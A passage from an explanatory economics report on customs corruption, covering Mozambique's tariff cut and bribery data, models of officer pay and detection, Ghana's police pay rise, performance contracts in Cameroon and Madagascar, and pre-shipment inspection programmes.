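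Some of the fall from 80 to 16 percent might have happened without the tariff cut. Sequeira calculated how much bribery fell on products that lost their tariff, then subtracted the change on products whose tariff stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in officers' pay or in clearance procedures. She estimates that the tariff cut reduced the probability of a bribe by 43 percentage points in the basic version, and by 30 points in a stricter version that allows the influence of product and firm characteristics to change after 2008. (The paper calls the second figure "30 percent", but the outcome is a probability, so the figure is in percentage points.) Each percentage point cut from the tariff lowered the chance of a bribe by a little over two points.

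A 30-point effect on some products cannot account for a 64-point fall across all of them, so either something else also reduced bribery or the shipments in the later rounds were different. The online filing system that LSE describes is an unlikely cause, because most of the fall had happened by 2008, two years before work on the system sped up.

The estimate also relies on a single round of bribe data from before the cut, covering 265 shipments, so Sequeira could not check whether bribery on the two groups of products had been moving in parallel. She could check this for the gap between South African and Mozambican trade records, and found no sign of divergence between 2006 and 2007. The proportions of perishable and differentiated products among the affected goods in her sample also changed after 2008, though she controlled for both.

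Trade records provide some support that does not depend on brokers' honesty. After the cut, the weight of affected goods that Mozambican importers declared rose by about 58 percent relative to other goods, while the weight that South African exporters reported for the same goods hardly changed. The simplest interpretation is that the goods had been crossing the border all along and importers now had no reason to hide them. Some importers may instead have begun to pass off goods from elsewhere as South African, since only South African goods qualified for the zero rate. But the two countries' quantity figures moved closer together, as one would expect if importers had begun to declare more honestly.

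The pattern of bribes before the tariff cut also mostly fits the idea that officers have a fixed minimum bribe. In 2007, brokers paid bribes on 96 percent of large firms' shipments and 67 percent of those from smaller firms, which presumably had less duty to save. Agricultural goods are an exception, because only 13 percent of shipments involved a bribe even though Mozambique had protected these goods more heavily than manufactures. Sequeira found no reliable effect of shipping farm products on bribery once she accounted for other characteristics.

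### Why the bribes were so small

The economist Gordon Tullock noticed that people often buy political favours for a tiny fraction of what the favours are worth, which economists call the Tullock paradox. *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) gives the example of Mario Biaggi, a New York congressman who used his influence to save an enormous Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000.

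In Mozambique in 2007, the average bribe for tariff evasion was about 7 percent of the duty it saved. At that rate, the bribe on the container of shoes would be $1,050, only $50 above the officer's minimum. The importer's expected gain would be $12,450.

The 7 percent is a rough figure, because brokers did not record how much duty each client evaded. Sequeira calculated the saving from the brokers' rule of thumb that a bribe let the importer hide half the value or quantity of his goods. If importers really hid a quarter, the saving was half as large and the bribe was 14 percent of it. If they hid three-quarters, the bribe was under 5 percent. Importers kept most of what they saved under any of these assumptions. The ratio also varied between shipments, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

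Sequeira and Djankov had put the ratio at 0.2 percent, which they describe once as a share of the duty due and once as a share of the duty evaded. If they meant duty due, and importers hid half their goods, the bribe was 0.4 percent of the saving, still far below 7 percent. Different ways of averaging may explain much of the remaining gap. The 7 percent is an average of the ratios on individual shipments. If the 0.2 percent instead compares the average bribe with the average duty, a few very large shipments could have pulled it down. For a $275 bribe to equal 0.2 percent of the duty, the duty would have to be $137,500, which at a 20 percent tariff means a shipment worth nearly $700,000. The 7 percent figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary shipment.

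Bribes are this small partly because officers run little risk in taking them. Sequeira and Djankov suppose that a customs officer in Maputo clears about 50 shipments a month and takes a bribe on 53 percent of them. If each bribe carried the 2 percent risk in the example, she would have a 41 percent chance of dismissal every month. The real risk must have been much smaller. Bribes could also have brought her more than six times her salary, so she had a lot to lose and would have accepted small bribes only if detection was very unlikely. Low risk explains why she would accept a small bribe, but not why she didn't ask for more when the importer would have paid it.

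Competition among officers could explain that, but brokers in Maputo seem to have had little choice of whom to bribe. The Hindu's *What is Tullock paradox in public policy* describes how politicians who ask for less can take business from those who ask for more. Brokers who could choose among inspectors would likewise go to the cheapest, pushing bribes towards the minimum an officer would accept. In Maputo, officers worked shifts of six to eight hours, and cargo could not sit in the port unless the broker had submitted its papers, so Sequeira and Djankov treat the matching of brokers and officials as effectively random. They also found that the ratio of bribe to duty declined only slightly as tariffs rose. If competition had driven bribes down to a fixed minimum, importers with more duty to save would have paid about the same as everyone else, and the ratio would have fallen steeply.

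Competition among officers may have mattered more after 2008. By 2011–12, the bribes importers still paid to evade duty had dropped to 0.8 percent of the duty saved, possibly because officers had fewer taxed goods on which to sell evasion and accepted less for it. However, Sequeira had few such bribes to measure by then.

The stable ratio suggests that officers received a share of the saving, but a small one, so brokers probably had the stronger bargaining position. Rasmusen and Ramseyer mention that a buyer of political favours may be able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It isn't obvious why a broker could do this to a customs officer, who could respond with a four-day inspection. Perhaps long haggling was dangerous for both sides. Sequeira and Djankov point out that the more an officer probes a client's willingness to pay, the greater the risk of exposure. A customary price would avoid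 this, and the brokers' rule that a bribe hides half the goods suggests that such conventions existed. A low customary price could have persisted simply because everybody expected it.

Bribes might also stay low if an officer and a broker deal with each other repeatedly and the officer accepts less to keep the broker's business. This is unlikely to explain the low bribes in Maputo, where officers changed posts often and brokers seldom dealt regularly with the same officer.

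Other explanations apply better to politics than to customs. Tullock himself pointed to political accountability and to free-riding within interest groups, according to the CESifo working paper *Where are the Rent Seekers?* An importer who bribes an inspector keeps the saving for himself, so he cannot free-ride on anyone. He also has what he paid for once the container leaves the gate, apart from the small chance of an audit. Lobbyists, by contrast, risk having a later legislature repeal the law they bought, and some scholars argue that this is why they pay little.

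Rasmusen and Ramseyer's model is also about legislators, but it may apply in part to customs. In it, voters who dislike a law punish every legislator if it passes, however each one voted. A legislator who expects the law to pass anyway will therefore sell his vote for almost nothing, because he will be punished either way. If all the legislators expect the law to fail, each may refuse a small bribe because he alone would be blamed for supporting it. A customs inspector decides on her container alone rather than by vote. But if she expects her colleagues to take bribes until the government replaces them all, staying honest will not save her job. She would then accept a smaller bribe, although there is no evidence from Maputo to test this.

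A small bribe leaves the importer room to pay more, whatever kept the price down. If the government doubles the officer's risk from 2 to 4 percent, the smallest bribe she will accept rises to $2,000. The importer still gains $11,500 by paying it, so the false declaration goes ahead. Modest improvements in supervision may therefore raise the price of a bribe without preventing it.

### Whether the bribes moved elsewhere

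Imports from South Africa barely responded to the tariff cut. Sequeira estimates that a 1 percent cut in the tariff rate raised these imports by about 0.1 percent relative to imports from the rest of the world. She also surveyed 190 Mozambican firms in 2006 and 2010 and found that those whose inputs had become duty-free did not import noticeably more.

One reason may be that importers had not been paying the full tariff. An importer who hid half his shipment from a 20 percent tariff, and paid 7 percent of the saving as a bribe, spent 10.7 percent of the shipment's value on duty and bribe together, so abolishing the tariff saved him only about half as much as the official rate implied. When Sequeira replaced official rates with estimates of what importers really paid, the response of trade was 1.24 to 5 times as large, depending on the method. Even five times 0.1 percent is a modest response,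 so evasion is probably only part of the explanation.

Alternatively, officers may have replaced the lost income by extorting money. Importers would then have exchanged one cost for another and had little reason to buy more. After 2008 officers did mostly take bribes for places in the queue, for overlooking real or invented faults in documents, and for letting cargo skip procedures such as scanning. Payments for speed seem to have made little difference, since shipments cleared in about the same time with or without a bribe. The port was working at only 30 percent of capacity in 2009, so congestion looks like a pretext.

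Sequeira found that, among shipments with a bribe, the chance that the bribe was coercive rose by 32 to 44 percentage points more for products that had lost their tariff than for others. This could happen even if officers extorted bribes no more often than before, because removing bribes for evasion makes coercive bribes a larger share of the total.

The overall frequencies suggest that little bribery moved from tariff evasion to other purposes. In 2007, about 39 percent of bribes were for something other than tariff evasion, and these affected 31 percent of all shipments. In 2008, bribes for any purpose affected only 26 percent of shipments. Some bribery may have shifted to port staff and others outside customs, who were the main recipients on roughly 2 percent of shipments in 2007 and 4 percent in 2011–12, but these numbers are small.

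Sequeira concludes that displacement offset less than 10 percent of the decline in corruption. After the tariff cut, customs officers' income from bribes was 46 percent of its 2007 level. *Displacing corruption*, an earlier working paper on the cut, also reports that bribes to customs officers for tariff evasion fell 60 percent and that other kinds of bribery partly offset this fall.

Before 2008, officers could have extorted money from importers of high-tariff goods, but they mostly took bribes to help them evade tariffs instead, so extortion was presumably less profitable. To extort money, an officer has to find out which importers are in a hurry and what they can afford, and her victim has a reason to complain. Sequeira sees the limited displacement as support for a prediction from the economist Dean Yang's work on the Philippines, that corruption shifts less to other forms when those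 forms cost more.

The tariff cut is good evidence that the value an officer controls at the gate is a cause of bribery. Officers at the same port, dealing with the same kinds of brokers, took fewer bribes on goods that had become duty-free than on goods that were still taxed. They had not simply become more honest, because they still took bribes to help importers evade duty on the taxed goods. But a government that needs the revenue cannot abolish every duty, and an officer who can delay a container can still demand a bribe when the duty is zero.

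## Pay, tenure and the risk of dismissal

A government that needs the revenue from import duties can still make its customs officers harder to bribe, by catching more of those who take bribes or by giving officers more to lose if they are caught. Many governments have raised pay for this reason, hoping that officers will not risk a good salary for a bribe.

### The wage that deters a bribe

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would hurt. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, reduces the argument to one equation. An honest officer earns her wage, w. An officer who takes a bribe, b, keeps both wage and bribe if nobody catches her. If her superiors do catch her, which happens with probability p, she loses the bribe and drops to v, the wage of her next best job.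 Honesty and bribery are worth the same to her when

w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

Collecting the wage terms on the left gives pw − pv = (1 − p)b, and so

w − v = b(1 − p)/p

The premium over her next best job must therefore equal the bribe multiplied by the odds against detection. (The previous section's formula let a dismissed officer keep the bribe, which makes little difference when detection is rare.)

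At Mozambique's rate of 7 percent of the duty saved, the bribe for the container of shoes declared at half its value would be $1,050. If the officer's superiors catch 2 percent of bribes, the odds against detection are 49 to 1, so the premium has to be 49 × $1,050 = $51,450. An officer dismissed with 20 years left in her career would lose this amount over those years, which comes to about $2,600 a year, ignoring interest.

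The importer, however, was willing to pay up to $13,500, and ruling out a bribe of that size would take a premium of $661,500, or about $33,000 a year. If a government set pay by the bribes it currently observed, importers would probably offer larger ones. Better detection lowers the premium, which would fall to $324,000 if superiors caught 4 percent of bribes.

An officer risks her whole career each time she takes a bribe, so the same pay premium deters her on every container she handles. She needs no more pay to stay honest over 500 containers a year than over five, as long as her superiors still catch the same share of bribes. High pay therefore costs less per container at a busy port than at a quiet border post.

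To offset the cost of the premium, Becker and Stigler suggested that the officer buy her job for a sum equal to the premium, or post a bond that she would forfeit if caught. Over her career she would then earn no more than in another job, but she would still lose a great deal if dismissed. In theory, the government could even cut its audits almost to nothing and raise the entry fee to compensate. But Olken points out that a government holding large entry fees would be tempted to dismiss honest officers and sell their jobs again. Few recruits in a poor country could raise $50,000, and those who borrowed it would start work in debt.

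### When tolerating bribes raises more revenue

If recruits cannot pay for their own wage premium, the treasury must, and the premium may cost more than the bribery it prevents. *Taxes and Bribery* (Besley and McLaren, 1993) compares three wages for tax inspectors, some of whom are honest by nature. A reservation wage matches what an inspector could earn elsewhere. An efficiency wage is high enough to deter bribery. A capitulation wage is below the reservation wage, so only dishonest people take the job, expecting to live partly on bribes.

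The invented figures below show when each wage leaves the treasury with the most money. An honest officer collects the full $30,000 on each container of shoes, and a dishonest one collects $15,000. At the reservation wage, one recruit in five is honest. The efficiency wage adds the $33,000 premium from the example above.

| Wage | Annual pay | Revenue after pay, 2 containers a year | Revenue after pay, 200 containers a year |
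|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | $10,000 | $26,000 | $3,590,000 |
| Efficiency | $43,000 | $17,000 | $5,957,000 |
| Capitulation | $2,000 | $28,000 | $2,998,000 |

The government does best to pay badly and tolerate bribes at the nearly idle post, but the same policy costs it almost $3 million a year at the busy one. If superiors caught only one bribe in 10,000, however, the premium would be about $6.7 million a year, more than all the tax due on 200 containers, and the government would be better off tolerating bribery even there. If it could also find hardly any honest recruits, it might as well pay badly too.

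This comparison counts only revenue, net of administrative costs. An officer paid $2,000 a year needs other income, and if few importers at her post have duty to evade, she will probably extort it from those who have declared honestly.

### Rewards for finding fraud

A government can also pay inspectors for each fraud they report. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) models an inspector who monitors pollution from a factory. Much like a customs officer, she can report a violation or take a bribe to ignore it. Mookherjee and Png conclude that society should eliminate bribery, because the prospect of bribes is an inefficient way to make her look for violations. Rewards can motivate her instead. Harsher penalties for corruption may increase pollution in their model, perhaps because an inspector who cannot profit from a violation has less reason to search for one.

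An inspector's reward for reporting fraud may be much smaller than the bribe an importer would pay to hide it. Suppose an inspector discovers that a shipment of shoes is worth twice its declared value. If she reports it, the importer must pay $15,000 in missing duty and a $15,000 fine, so he would gain from any bribe under $30,000 that kept her quiet. Inspectors at Toamasina receive 5 to 20 percent of the fines they impose, which here would be $750 to $3,000. This reward raises the smallest bribe she would accept, but the importer can easily offer more.

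Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, work out how large the reward must be. Bribery stops when

r ≥ f − q(F₁ + F₂)

Here r is the reward, f is what the importer pays if the officer reports him, q is the chance that someone discovers the bribe, and F₁ and F₂ are the bribery fines on the importer and the officer. If f is $30,000, the chance of discovery is 5 percent, and the bribery fines are $30,000 and $50,000, the reward must be at least $26,000, which would leave the treasury at most $4,000 of the $30,000 it collected.

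A reward of that size also makes it profitable for an officer to accuse honest importers. If the authorities expose a fraction z of false accusations and fine her F for each, she gains from making one whenever the reward r exceeds zF/(1 − z). With a $26,000 reward and a $50,000 fine, the authorities would have to expose at least 34 percent of false accusations to deter her. That would be difficult for accusations about the value of shoes, which have no standard price. She could demand money for dropping a false claim, much as officers in Maputo did with the transit bond.

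Polinsky and Shavell show that the best reward is either the largest that does not tempt officers to make false accusations or the smallest that stops bribery. Unless detection is good enough for a single reward to prevent both collusive and coercive bribes, the lower reward leaves collusive bribes in place and the higher one replaces them with coercive bribes. Extortion weakens enforcement too, because it reduces the advantage of obeying the law. If an evader can expect to lose $1,000 in fines and an honest importer $200 to extortion, evasion costs only $800 more than honesty. Their model assumes that nobody can bribe the investigators who look for bribery, which is optimistic for many customs services.

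### Good pay and little risk at Toamasina

Inspectors at Toamasina have much of what Becker and Stigler recommended. According to Chalendard and colleagues, inspectors earn about $11,000 a year, 21 times Madagascar's GDP per head. They also get a share of fines and can earn bonuses of up to $1,000 a quarter for speed, fraud detection and revenue. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* reports that 15,000 people applied for 300 customs jobs advertised in 2017. Yet corruption at the port appears widespread.

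Part of the explanation is how much tax each inspector controls. She oversees $17 million a year, and one percent of that is $170,000, more than 15 times her salary. If she let importers and brokers evade that one percent, they would keep most of the money, but a bribe of 7 percent of the evaded tax, the rate in Mozambique, would pay her $11,900 and more than double her income.

She also runs little risk. Even if she never found other work, she would lose about $220,000 in salary if dismissed with 20 years left. To deter her from taking $13,500 for one container, her superiors would need to catch and dismiss her about one time in 17. In a 2017 nationwide survey of inspectors, only 6 percent said unethical behaviour is punished, and only 23 percent believed their colleagues act with integrity. These are opinions, not dismissal rates, but an officer's decision to take a bribe depends on how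 likely she thinks she is to be punished.

Officers can also suffer for being honest. Nearly a third of the inspectors said traders threatened them regularly, and only 12 percent thought promotion depended on merit. Becker and Stigler assume that an honest officer simply keeps her wage, so their condition understates the pay needed where refusing a bribe puts her in danger.

A 2003 study of Buenos Aires hospitals by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, summarised by Olken, provides some evidence that pay and detection work together. It compared what procurement officers paid for identical supplies before and after a crackdown on corruption began in September 1996. Prices fell by about 15 percent in the first nine months, when monitoring was strictest, and were about 10 percent below their original level after monitoring eased. Better-paid officers obtained reliably larger price cuts only in this later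 period, when each additional 10 percent of pay above what an officer could earn elsewhere went with prices about 2.5 percent lower. This roughly fits the idea that pay makes no difference when nobody is checking, and that strict checks deter even badly paid officers.

Detection may also fail to lead to punishment. In an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 percent. The share of road spending that went missing fell from about 28 to 19 percent, and relatives of local officials became more likely to get paid work on the projects. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and neglected procedures, which did not prove theft. Customs managers have a similar problem when an inspector accepts a low value for a shipment of shoes, because the low value does not prove bribery.

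### Ghana doubles police pay

In July 2010 Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2016) tests the effect using truck drivers' records of what they paid on the route from Tema, a port in Ghana, to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The records cover 2,147 trips between 2006 and 2012, with almost 35,000 stops in Ghana. Ghanaian customs officers worked on the same road but did not receive the rise, so the study could compare changes in police behaviour with changes in theirs.

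Relative to customs officers, police spent 1.6 minutes longer demanding a bribe at each stop, an increase of 19 percent. The average payment per stop rose by at least 25 percent, or about 25 US cents. The share of trucks that police let through without payment also rose, from 10 to 19 percent. But police stopped trucks more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes per trip as before, and each trip cost them more.

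Becker and Stigler's condition can explain why the bribes did not fall, but not why they rose. Ghana did not increase enforcement along with pay, and an officer who runs no risk of dismissal has no reason to give up bribes when her salary rises. To explain the increase, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that police judged their incomes against a target, and that the pay rise raised this target by more than it raised their pay. They credit the idea to an Accra taxi driver, who told them that police now saw themselves as more important and wanted incomes to match. Relatives might also have begun to expect more money from better-paid officers, although the researchers doubt that this explains the whole increase. They could not test either explanation directly.

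The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because police bribes may already have been on a different trend from customs bribes before 2010. The result held when the researchers looked only at July 2009 to December 2011, and when they added the bribes that drivers of the same trucks paid in Burkina Faso, where police pay had not changed. Even if the increase only continued an earlier trend, there is no sign that higher pay reduced bribery.

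The survey included only trucks with their papers in order, so these bribes of about a dollar were coercive. They are weak evidence on whether higher pay, especially combined with a real chance of dismissal, would stop a customs officer from selling an undervaluation worth thousands. Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank working paper, cites some earlier studies in which higher public pay goes with less corruption and others that find no significant effect.

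### Performance contracts in Cameroon and Madagascar

Some customs services have tried to make an officer's position depend on measured results. Cameroon began a reform in 2007 that included installing ASYCUDA (Cantens, Raballand and Bilangna, *Reforming Customs by measuring performance*). In February 2010, the director general of customs introduced performance contracts with several front-line services at the port of Douala (Cantens, Raballand and Djeuwo, *Cameroon Customs reform*, 2011). Inspectors who signed had to be at their posts, work quickly and look for fraud (Likeng, Djeuwo and Bilangna, *Gazing Into the Mirror II*, 2011).

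The World Bank's *Cameroon Increases Customs Revenues by Implementing Performance Contracts* (2010) reports that customs collected over $15 million more in six months because it processed more declarations, despite a decline in economic activity. This suggests that inspectors worked faster, but not necessarily that they took fewer bribes. Clearing a backlog also brings forward revenue that customs would have collected later. Much of the published evidence comes from people involved in the reform. Likeng and colleagues, for example, include the director general who signed the contracts.

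Madagascar introduced contracts for 15 inspectors at Toamasina in October 2016. The World Bank, which supported the reform with money and advice, describes seven initial indicators covering clearance speed, fraud detection and revenue. The best inspectors could earn bonuses, training and faster promotion. But some inspectors made so much from bribes that no bonus could match it, so the designers relied more on the threat of moving poor performers to posts with fewer opportunities for corruption. Customs transferred six of the 15. It then advertised the vacancies to all the country's inspectors and had a panel choose replacements, which it had never done before for Toamasina.

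National customs revenue almost doubled between 2014 and 2018, but the contracts can explain only part of this. Revenue grew by 16 percent in 2015, before anyone had signed a contract, and by 22 percent in 2017. As a share of GDP, it rose much less, from 4.9 percent in 2014 to 5.7 percent in 2017. The increase in revenue per container, from $3,435 in 2016 to $5,020 in 2018, is more encouraging, though changes in the goods arriving could have contributed.

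The contracts seem to have worked better against coercive bribes than against collusive ones. According to the World Bank, inspectors' most common practice had been to hold cargo until somebody paid, and this became less frequent. Delays show up in the clearance data, so an inspector who held containers for bribes risked her position, but one who took a bribe to accept a false value could clear the goods quickly and score well. The most corrupt inspectors collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they obtained the most valuable consignments. Some inspectors also learned to game the indicators, which customs then had to adjust.

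In theory, even a temporary crackdown could have a lasting effect. Suppose an officer's chance of getting caught equals the share of her colleagues who are honest, because honest colleagues report her. If her pay premium is twice the bribe, she will take it only when more than two-thirds of her colleagues are corrupt. A crackdown that brought corruption below that level would make honesty the better choice for everyone, and officers would stay honest after it ended. Olken uses a similar model to show how the same country could settle into either widespread honesty or widespread corruption.

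Madagascar's reform doesn't seem to have got that far. After a new president took office in 2019, the government replaced the director general and several senior officers. Customs extended the contracts to more offices but monitored them less closely, and the threat of punishment was no longer credible. By the end of the year, the World Bank was warning that the earlier gains could be lost.

### How long officers should stay

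Governments often rotate officers to keep them from forming corrupt relationships with brokers. Evidence from Maputo and Toamasina appears to conflict on whether this helps.

| | Maputo | Toamasina |
|---|---|---|
| Time in post | As little as six weeks, under a policy of frequent rotation | Varied between inspectors |
| Effect of time in post | A short stay gave officers reason to extract money quickly | Inspectors who had been at the port longer were more likely to collude |
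| Type of bribe | Coercive and collusive | Collusive |
| Evidence | An explanation the researchers did not test | A correlation across inspectors |

Mozambique merged customs into its tax authority in 2006 and then began moving officers frequently between terminals and ports. Sequeira and Djankov suggest that these moves gave officers a stronger incentive to extract bribes than port staff had in Durban, where unions helped staff keep their jobs for longer. The argument is most convincing for coercive bribes on transit cargo, because an officer who is about to leave loses little if South African importers stop coming. Niehaus and Sukhtankar's study of an Indian employment programme, which Olken summarises, supports this reasoning. When officials could expect to steal more from one type of project, they stole less from another, presumably to avoid losing their positions.

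At Toamasina, by contrast, Chalendard and colleagues studied arrangements that let brokers evade tax. Brokers based in the town were also more likely to take part, which suggests that personal relationships helped. But long tenure may not have caused the collusion, since corrupt inspectors had more reason to stay at the port and may have had the money or connections to do so.

The two findings are compatible if rotation makes collusion harder and extortion more attractive. Rotation does not prevent collusion, though. Brokers in Maputo met customs officers often but seldom dealt regularly with the same one, and they still bribed officers to evade duty. Rotation can also weaken the threat of transfer, which was the main sanction in Madagascar's contracts. Inspectors at Toamasina risked losing a desirable post, a threat that means little to an officer who expects to move within six weeks anyway.

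## Hiring outside inspectors: pre-shipment inspection

Even with better pay, closer supervision and rotation, a customs officer still judges what a shipment is worth. A government that distrusts its officers can also use pre-shipment inspection, hiring a private firm to examine the goods in the exporting country and send back its own assessment of their quantity, value and classification. Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, counted 50 developing countries that had used it by the end of 2000.

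*The Background, Requirements, and Future of the GATT/WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement* (Rome, 1998) dates pre-shipment inspection to 1965, when Zaire hired SGS, a Swiss inspection company. For about 15 years, governments mainly wanted inspectors to catch importers who overstated prices to move money abroad. An importer who pays $150,000 for $100,000 of shoes can have the seller put the difference in a foreign bank account. The focus shifted to customs fraud after Indonesia hired SGS for customs work in 1985.

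### Two values for the same shoes

The government's contract with the firm specifies which goods need inspection. It usually exempts shipments below a certain value, which Yang puts at between $500 and $5,000 depending on the country. The firm typically charges about 1 percent of the value of the goods, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment, so inspecting the $100,000 container of shoes would cost $1,000. The procedure, which Rome takes from a World Bank report, has five main steps:

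1. The importer arranges payment through his bank and tells the inspection firm's local office about the order.
2. The local office sends an inspection order to its affiliate in the exporting country, which asks the seller for price lists, a draft invoice and shipping details.
3. An inspector examines the shoes where the seller makes or stores them. As a separate check, the firm compares the invoice price with the prices of similar goods from the same country.
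4. The firm issues a report of findings. The seller needs a copy to get paid by the importer's bank, and other copies go to the importer, customs and sometimes the central bank.
5. When the shoes arrive, the importer submits the report with his customs declaration, pays the duty and collects the goods.

Many governments also require a tamper-resistant seal on the container, so that nobody can add goods after the inspection.

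Suppose the seller's invoice gives a price of $12 a pair and the firm believes the shoes are worth $20. The firm enters its own taxable value in its report without making the seller correct the invoice. The government now has two values for the same shoes, and the tax bills based on them would differ by $12,000.

Customs officers still collect the duty in nearly all of these programmes, so the report raises no money unless somebody compares the two values and demands the missing $12,000. An honest officer could do this before releasing the goods. If the importer has bribed the officer to accept $12 a pair, the officer's superior or the finance ministry would have to compare the report with the tax receipt afterwards.

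Comparing the duty implied by the inspection firm's reports with the duty customs collected is much cheaper than an ordinary fraud investigation. A ministry could rank thousands of shipments by the gap and start with the largest. But Yang warns that the officials who receive the reports may not know how to use them or may be corrupt themselves. Some governments may have hired inspectors only because international lenders pressed them to, and never used the results.

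An honest importer could also use the report to resist extortion. An officer in Maputo who threatened to value the shoes at $30 a pair would have to explain why an inspector who saw them at the factory had accepted $20.

### Duty revenue before and after inspection

Yang used data on 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000 to test whether inspection raises revenue. In 19 of them, he could observe import duties before and after the government hired inspectors. He measured how each country's revenue changed when inspection began, after allowing for its own long-term trend and for changes common to all countries in a given year. Simply comparing countries that hired inspectors with those that didn't would have been misleading, because poorer countries and those with more corrupt bureaucracies were more likely to hire them.

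Governments collected 15 to 30 percent more in import duties during the first five years of an inspection programme than they would have without it. Revenue from other taxes barely changed, which suggests that the increase did not simply come from better tax collection in general or an economic boom. Average tariff rates did not change reliably either.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, Yang (2005) described the effect as an increase of 6 to 8 percentage points in the annual growth of import duties. The two results are closer than they look, because if duties would otherwise have stayed constant, extra growth of 6 to 8 percent a year would leave them 20 to 27 percent higher on average over five years. However, the graph in the published article looks more like a jump followed by a plateau than steady growth.

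The evidence from other taxes is imprecise. Yang estimates almost no change in revenue from them in the first five years, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 17 percent to a rise of about 21 percent. It is more reassuring that the effect on duties stayed much the same when he controlled for other tax revenue.

A new finance minister might have hired inspectors and reformed customs at the same time. Countries were roughly four times as likely to start inspection in the year after the finance minister changed. Yang therefore re-estimated the effect using only periods in which the country kept the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs. The effect was, if anything, larger, at about 33 percent. A change of leadership therefore can't explain the effect, but a minister could still have hired inspectors and then replaced much of the customs staff within the same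 term.

Trade records suggest that importers began to declare goods more honestly. In the first five years, the value of imports that customs recorded rose by about 7 percent relative to what trading partners said they had exported, and misclassification seems to have declined. If the increase in declared value affected all goods equally, it would raise duties by only about 7 percent, but duties in these countries rose by 26 percent. The rest could have come from better classification, or from larger increases in declared value on the most heavily taxed goods. Yang had before-and-after trade records for only nine countries, so this evidence is inconclusive.

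The gains were large enough to pay for the inspectors. Yang's calculation uses his lowest estimate of the effect and assumes that firms inspect 90 percent of imports:

| For every $100 of imports | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inspection fees | $0.90 |
| Import duties before inspection | $15.25 |
| Import duties with inspection | $17.54 |
| Increase in duties | $2.29 |
| Increase per dollar of fees | $2.55 |

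The result depends heavily on the level of duties. If a country collected duties worth only 5 percent of its imports, the same proportional improvement would bring in $0.75, and the inspectors would still cost $0.90. On these assumptions, inspection pays for itself only when duties are at least 6 percent of import value.

### Countries where undervaluation grew

An average across 19 countries can hide failures in some of them. Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006), in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, looked at three countries separately and found that undervaluation increased in two after inspection began. The table gives their results, those of an earlier version published by the World Bank, and the programme dates Yang collected.

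| | Inspection programme up to the end of 2000 | Undervaluation, earlier version | Undervaluation, 2006 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | From September 1997 | Increased | Increased |
| Indonesia | April 1985 to April 1997 | No significant change | Increased |
| Philippines | April 1987 to March 2000 | Decreased | Decreased |

The change in the Indonesian result between versions suggests that it is sensitive to method. The other two results are more consistent.

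The findings are compatible, even though all three countries are in Yang's sample. Inspection could have raised revenue in most of the 19 countries and failed in Argentina. The researchers also measured different things. Duty revenue can rise while undervaluation gets worse. This can happen if inspectors stop importers from hiding or misclassifying goods and some importers switch to declaring false prices, which are harder to prove.

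Inspection might even increase fraud by making customs officers less careful. Anson and colleagues show in a theoretical model that its effect on fraud could go either way. Suppose customs officers used to catch 20 percent of undervalued shipments, but catch only 5 percent once a firm starts inspecting goods abroad, because they leave the job to the firm. If the finance ministry uses the firm's reports to catch another 10 percent, the importer's risk of being caught has fallen from 20 to 15 percent, even though the government now pays for two sets of inspectors.

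Johnson (2001), in *Committing to Civil Service Reform*, concludes that pre-shipment inspection works best where customs already performs fairly well, because it makes evaders cheaper to catch. It is likely to be a financial burden for a government that does nothing else about customs corruption. Unfortunately, the governments most likely to hire inspectors were those with the most corrupt bureaucracies. Still, Chalendard found in a separate working paper that inspection significantly reduced the discrepancies in trade statistics that researchers use as a sign of evasion.

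### Bribes on inspected cargo in Maputo

Brokers' records from Mozambique show that inspecting goods abroad does not remove the need to bribe officers at home. Sequeira found that before the 2008 tariff cut, brokers paid bribes on 68 percent of shipments that had gone through pre-shipment inspection, compared with 80 percent of all shipments. After the cut, they paid bribes on 10 percent of inspected shipments.

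Inspection may not explain even the modest difference between 68 and 80 percent. When Sequeira compared shipments with similar goods, firms and brokers, inspected shipments were only one percentage point less likely to involve a bribe, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Inspection was associated with smaller bribes in one of her models, but there was no reliable difference in the others.

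These figures do not show what the bribes on inspected cargo bought. Tariff evasion was the main reason for bribes before the cut, so officers were probably ignoring some of the inspectors' reports. But an officer can also demand money for a place in the queue, and an accurate report from abroad gives the importer little protection against that. Bribery fell sharply after 2008, which suggests that removing the duty reduced it far more than inspecting the goods had.

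### When customs and the inspector collude

An outside inspector makes bribery riskier for the importer. If he bribes only the customs officer, the inspection firm's report may expose her, and if he bribes only the inspector, an honest officer may open the container and expose the inspector. *Mutual Supervision in Preshipment Inspection Programs*, by Dequiedt, Geourjon and Rota-Graziosi, treats the firm and customs as able to supervise each other. A calculation using the figures from the earlier bribery example shows when such supervision might work.

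In that example, undervaluing the shoes saves the importer $15,000, which he must repay with an equal fine if caught, and the officer's job rent is $50,000. Suppose first that the inspection firm is honest, and let r be the chance that the government notices the gap between the two values and proves the fraud. If this is the only way to catch either of them, the importer will pay at most $15,000 − $30,000r, and the officer will accept no less than $50,000r. They cannot agree on a bribe if

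r > S/(S + F + J)

where S is the duty saved, F the fine and J the officer's job rent. Here the threshold is $15,000/$80,000, or about 19 percent. A government that follows up one discrepancy in four would therefore deter this fraud, while one that follows up one in ten would not. For a shipment worth twice as much, with twice the fine, the threshold rises to 27 percent.

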